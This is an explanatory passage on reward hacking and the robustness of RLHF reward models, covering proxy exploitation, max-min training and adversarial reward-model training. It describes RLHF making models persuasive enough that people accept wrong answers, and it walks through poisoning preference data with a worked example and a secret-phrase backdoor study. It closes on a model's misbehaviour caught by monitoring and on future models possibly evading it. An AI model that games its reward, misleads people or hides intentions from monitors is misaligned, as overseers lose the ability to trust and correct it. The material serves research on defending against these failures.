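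The tests in this case automatically checked finished work. A developer might use outside checks like these to decide when to stop optimising a learned reward, but a policy that exploits them can make true reward seem to be rising after it has started to fall.

Human judgement can weaken in the same way. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* describes research in which RLHF made models more persuasive, so people accepted their incorrect answers more often. Collecting more of these judgements would measure this error more precisely but would not correct it.

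### Altered inputs and corrupted comparisons

Reward models are also fragile when someone changes their inputs deliberately. The perturbations in *Reward Auditor* were meant to resemble ordinary use, but an attacker can try many changes and keep the most damaging one, so average accuracy under ordinary changes overstates how well a reward model withstands attack. The automated search by Kwa and colleagues found no string with an enormous score, but an attack can succeed if a bad response merely outscores the good ones for the same prompt.

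Corrupting the comparisons may take very little data, because an attacker can target a feature that honest comparisons rarely cover. Suppose 65,000 comparisons include 100 in which only one response contains some unusual word, and the responses are otherwise equally good. Honest labelers split evenly, so the word is worth 0. An attacker then adds 300 comparisons that all favour it. The word has now won 350 times and lost 50, and under the Bradley-Terry model its value becomes

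ln(350/50) = ln 7 ≈ 1.95

Fewer than half a percent of the comparisons have given the word a learned reward of almost 2 points. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.5, a response containing the word becomes 49 times as likely as an otherwise equal one without it, and with β = 0.1, about 280 million times as likely. The same 300 comparisons would add only 0.03 to the reward for a feature that 20,000 evenly split comparisons already covered. In either case, accuracy on ordinary test comparisons would barely change.

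In experiments, corrupting a reward model has been easier than corrupting the policy trained on it. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studied attackers who mislabel comparisons so that harmful answers are rewarded when the prompt contains a secret phrase. Mislabelling about 0.5% of the data reduced the reward model's accuracy when the phrase was present, but roughly 5% was needed for the attack to carry over to the policy after reinforcement learning. That margin gives some protection against a single dishonest labeller, but less when a developer collects comparisons from the public.

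### Which limits survive an attack

Pessimism gives little protection against corrupted comparisons, because they count as evidence. In the example, the attacker raises the word's estimated value and also lowers its standard error from 0.20 to 0.15. If all members of an ensemble are trained on the corrupted data, they will share the error. Training each member on comparisons from different labelers helps if the attacker controls only a few labelers. Taking the minimum score then ignores an inflated score from one corrupted member, but that member can still cause good responses to be rejected by scoring them low. The median resists both problems as long as most members are uncorrupted.

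The cap on how much more likely a response can become holds however the reward is corrupted, because its proof doesn't use the reward. If the reference policy gives a bad response once in 10,000 answers, best-of-16 returns it at most 0.16% of the time, even if an attacker has made it the top-scoring response. But the cap is relative to the reference policy, so an attacker who corrupts the examples the reference policy learned from can make the bad response common before any selection.

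An attacker can achieve something similar without touching the data, by choosing the prompt. If the reference policy gives the bad response to a prompt 5% of the time, and the reward model prefers that response, best-of-16 returns it 56% of the time. An attacker can also try repeatedly. At a rate of 0.16% per answer, 1,000 attempts have about an 80% chance of producing the response at least once. A developer who expects attacks therefore has to limit selection and also either lower the reference policy's rate of bad responses on hostile prompts or block them with a separate filter.

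A KL or chi-squared penalty applied only in training gives weaker protection here, because it does not limit how the policy responds to prompts an attacker writes later.

### Training against the worst plausible reward

A designer can anticipate errors in a learned reward by asking how badly a policy could do under any true reward that fits the evidence. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) starts from Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward under a base policy. The method uses a max-min objective. An adversary picks the true reward that gives the policy the lowest score, from all those that have a given correlation r with the proxy, and the designer chooses the policy for which this lowest score is highest.

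The adversary's problem has an exact solution. As before, rescale the proxy p and the true reward t to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. Every true reward in the set then has the form

t = r · p + √(1 − r²) · u

where u is the part that the proxy does not account for. Under the base policy, u has mean 0, standard deviation 1 and no correlation with p. The adversary is otherwise free to choose it.

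Let z be how many times as often the new policy reaches a situation and takes an action there as the base policy does, and let G be the new policy's gain in the proxy. The adversary wants u to be low wherever z is high. But since u cannot correlate with p, the adversary can use only the part of z that the proxy doesn't explain, which is z − 1 − G·p. The mean square of this part under the base policy is C − 1 − G², where C is the coverage coefficient. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives the lowest possible gain in true reward:

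guaranteed gain = r · G − √(1 − r²) · √(C − 1 − G²)

Liu and colleagues derive this with Lagrange multipliers. Because they know the adversary's best choice, they don't have to train an adversary alongside the policy. They estimate z with a second network, as Laidlaw and colleagues did, and use PPO to maximise the formula.

The term −G² is the main change from the earlier penalty. Suppose half of the base policy's responses have a proxy score of 1, half have a score of −1, and r is 0.8. A policy that gives high-scoring responses 75% of the time, without favouring any of them over the others, has a proxy gain of 0.5 and a C of 1.25. The penalty is therefore zero and the guaranteed gain is 0.4, compared with 0.25 under the earlier bound.

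Another policy also gives high-scoring responses 75% of the time, but draws them from fewer than a quarter of the high-scoring responses available. Its proxy gain is the same, but C is 5 and the guaranteed gain is −0.76. The proxy doesn't explain why this policy prefers those responses, so in the worst case they are the bad ones. If a policy does something that the base policy never does, the correlation places no limit on how bad it could be.

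### What the worst case costs on average

Liu and colleagues tested the method on the five problems that Laidlaw and colleagues had used. The table shows true reward on each problem's original scale. It shows the worst case on the rescaled scale, where the base policy always scores 0. The worst case excludes behaviour that the base policy never showed.

| Environment | True reward, base policy | True reward, chi-squared penalty | True reward, max-min | Worst case, chi-squared penalty | Worst case, max-min |
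|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Chatbot | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

Max-min training improved the worst case in every environment, and by a very large factor in two. In three environments it lowered true reward, achieving about 75% of the chi-squared penalty's improvement over the base policy in traffic, 73% for tomatoes and 65% for the chatbot. It did slightly better than the penalty for glucose. It also did better in the pandemic task, but there the chi-squared policy was worse than the base policy, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues had reached −11.17 with the same kind of penalty.

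The comparison favours each method on a different measure, because Liu and colleagues chose the strength of the chi-squared penalty by its true reward and r for their own method by its worst case. Some of the improvement in the worst case came from estimating z more accurately. Training the second network for longer with the original penalty improved the worst case in all four environments where they tried this. In the tomato environment it reached −1.09, better than max-min.

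The max-min worst cases are still all below zero. The base policy's worst case is exactly 0, so none of these policies is guaranteed to improve on it. The optimiser should never prefer a policy with a negative worst case to the base policy, which suggests that estimating z and training with PPO lost much of the theoretical protection.

Results also depended heavily on r. In traffic, true reward was about −750 when r was 0.3 and −733 when it was 0.4, but every other value from 0.1 to 0.9 gave a policy worse than the base policy. In the pandemic task, every value of 0.6 or below gave a policy worse than the base policy, even though a low r is meant to be cautious because it admits more possible rewards. Liu and colleagues attribute the failures at low r to excessive caution, but caution alone should have kept the policy close to where it started.

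They suggest estimating the correlation r from a sample of trustworthy judgements and using the low end of the confidence interval. If 100 independent judgements give a correlation of 0.6, the 95% interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.71. In the traffic task, a range that wide would include both helpful and harmful settings.

Knowing more about the true reward reduces the performance lost by training for the worst case. A second version of the method assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration, with no negative weights. The adversary can then choose only the weights. True reward was −675 in traffic, almost as good as with the chi-squared penalty, and −9.90 in the pandemic task, the best of any method compared. The worst case over such rewards was 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic task. When the true reward also used features missing from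 the proxy, these worst-case figures fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

The adversary's weights can also help a designer find what the proxy lacks. For the pandemic policy trained with the chi-squared penalty, the adversary put a large weight on political cost, which the proxy had left out. It could do so only because the researchers had included political cost among that test's features.

### Training the reward model against an adversary

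Max-min training makes the policy cautious but leaves the reward model unchanged. A developer can instead search for responses that the reward model overrates and use them to correct it. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a policy to write unusual, poor responses that receive high scores. This policy exposed errors even in a 340-billion-parameter reward model. Adding these responses to the training data made reward models more robust, and RLHF became more stable and produced better policies.

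Repeated rounds of human feedback also correct a reward model, but they cover only what the current policy writes. An adversary searches for the errors directly, so it can find some before the main policy does. The method also needs a way to tell overrated responses from excellent ones. If it treats unusual, high-scoring responses as bad without asking people, the reward model may learn to reject good answers for being unusual. If people check the responses, they can miss persuasive mistakes.

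A search may also stop finding errors because it has reached its own limits, and a stronger policy, or one that trains for longer, may find more. Pan and colleagues point out that if a developer adds the output of a detector of bad behaviour to the training objective, the policy will optimise against the detector too. The detector then has to withstand the same search as the reward.

With this problem in mind, METR described GPT-5.6 Sol's fairly open misbehaviour as partly reassuring, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught it. It credited OpenAI with not training against the model's written reasoning, which would pressure the model to hide its intentions. METR warns that if future models misbehave much less visibly, they may have learned to evade the monitoring.
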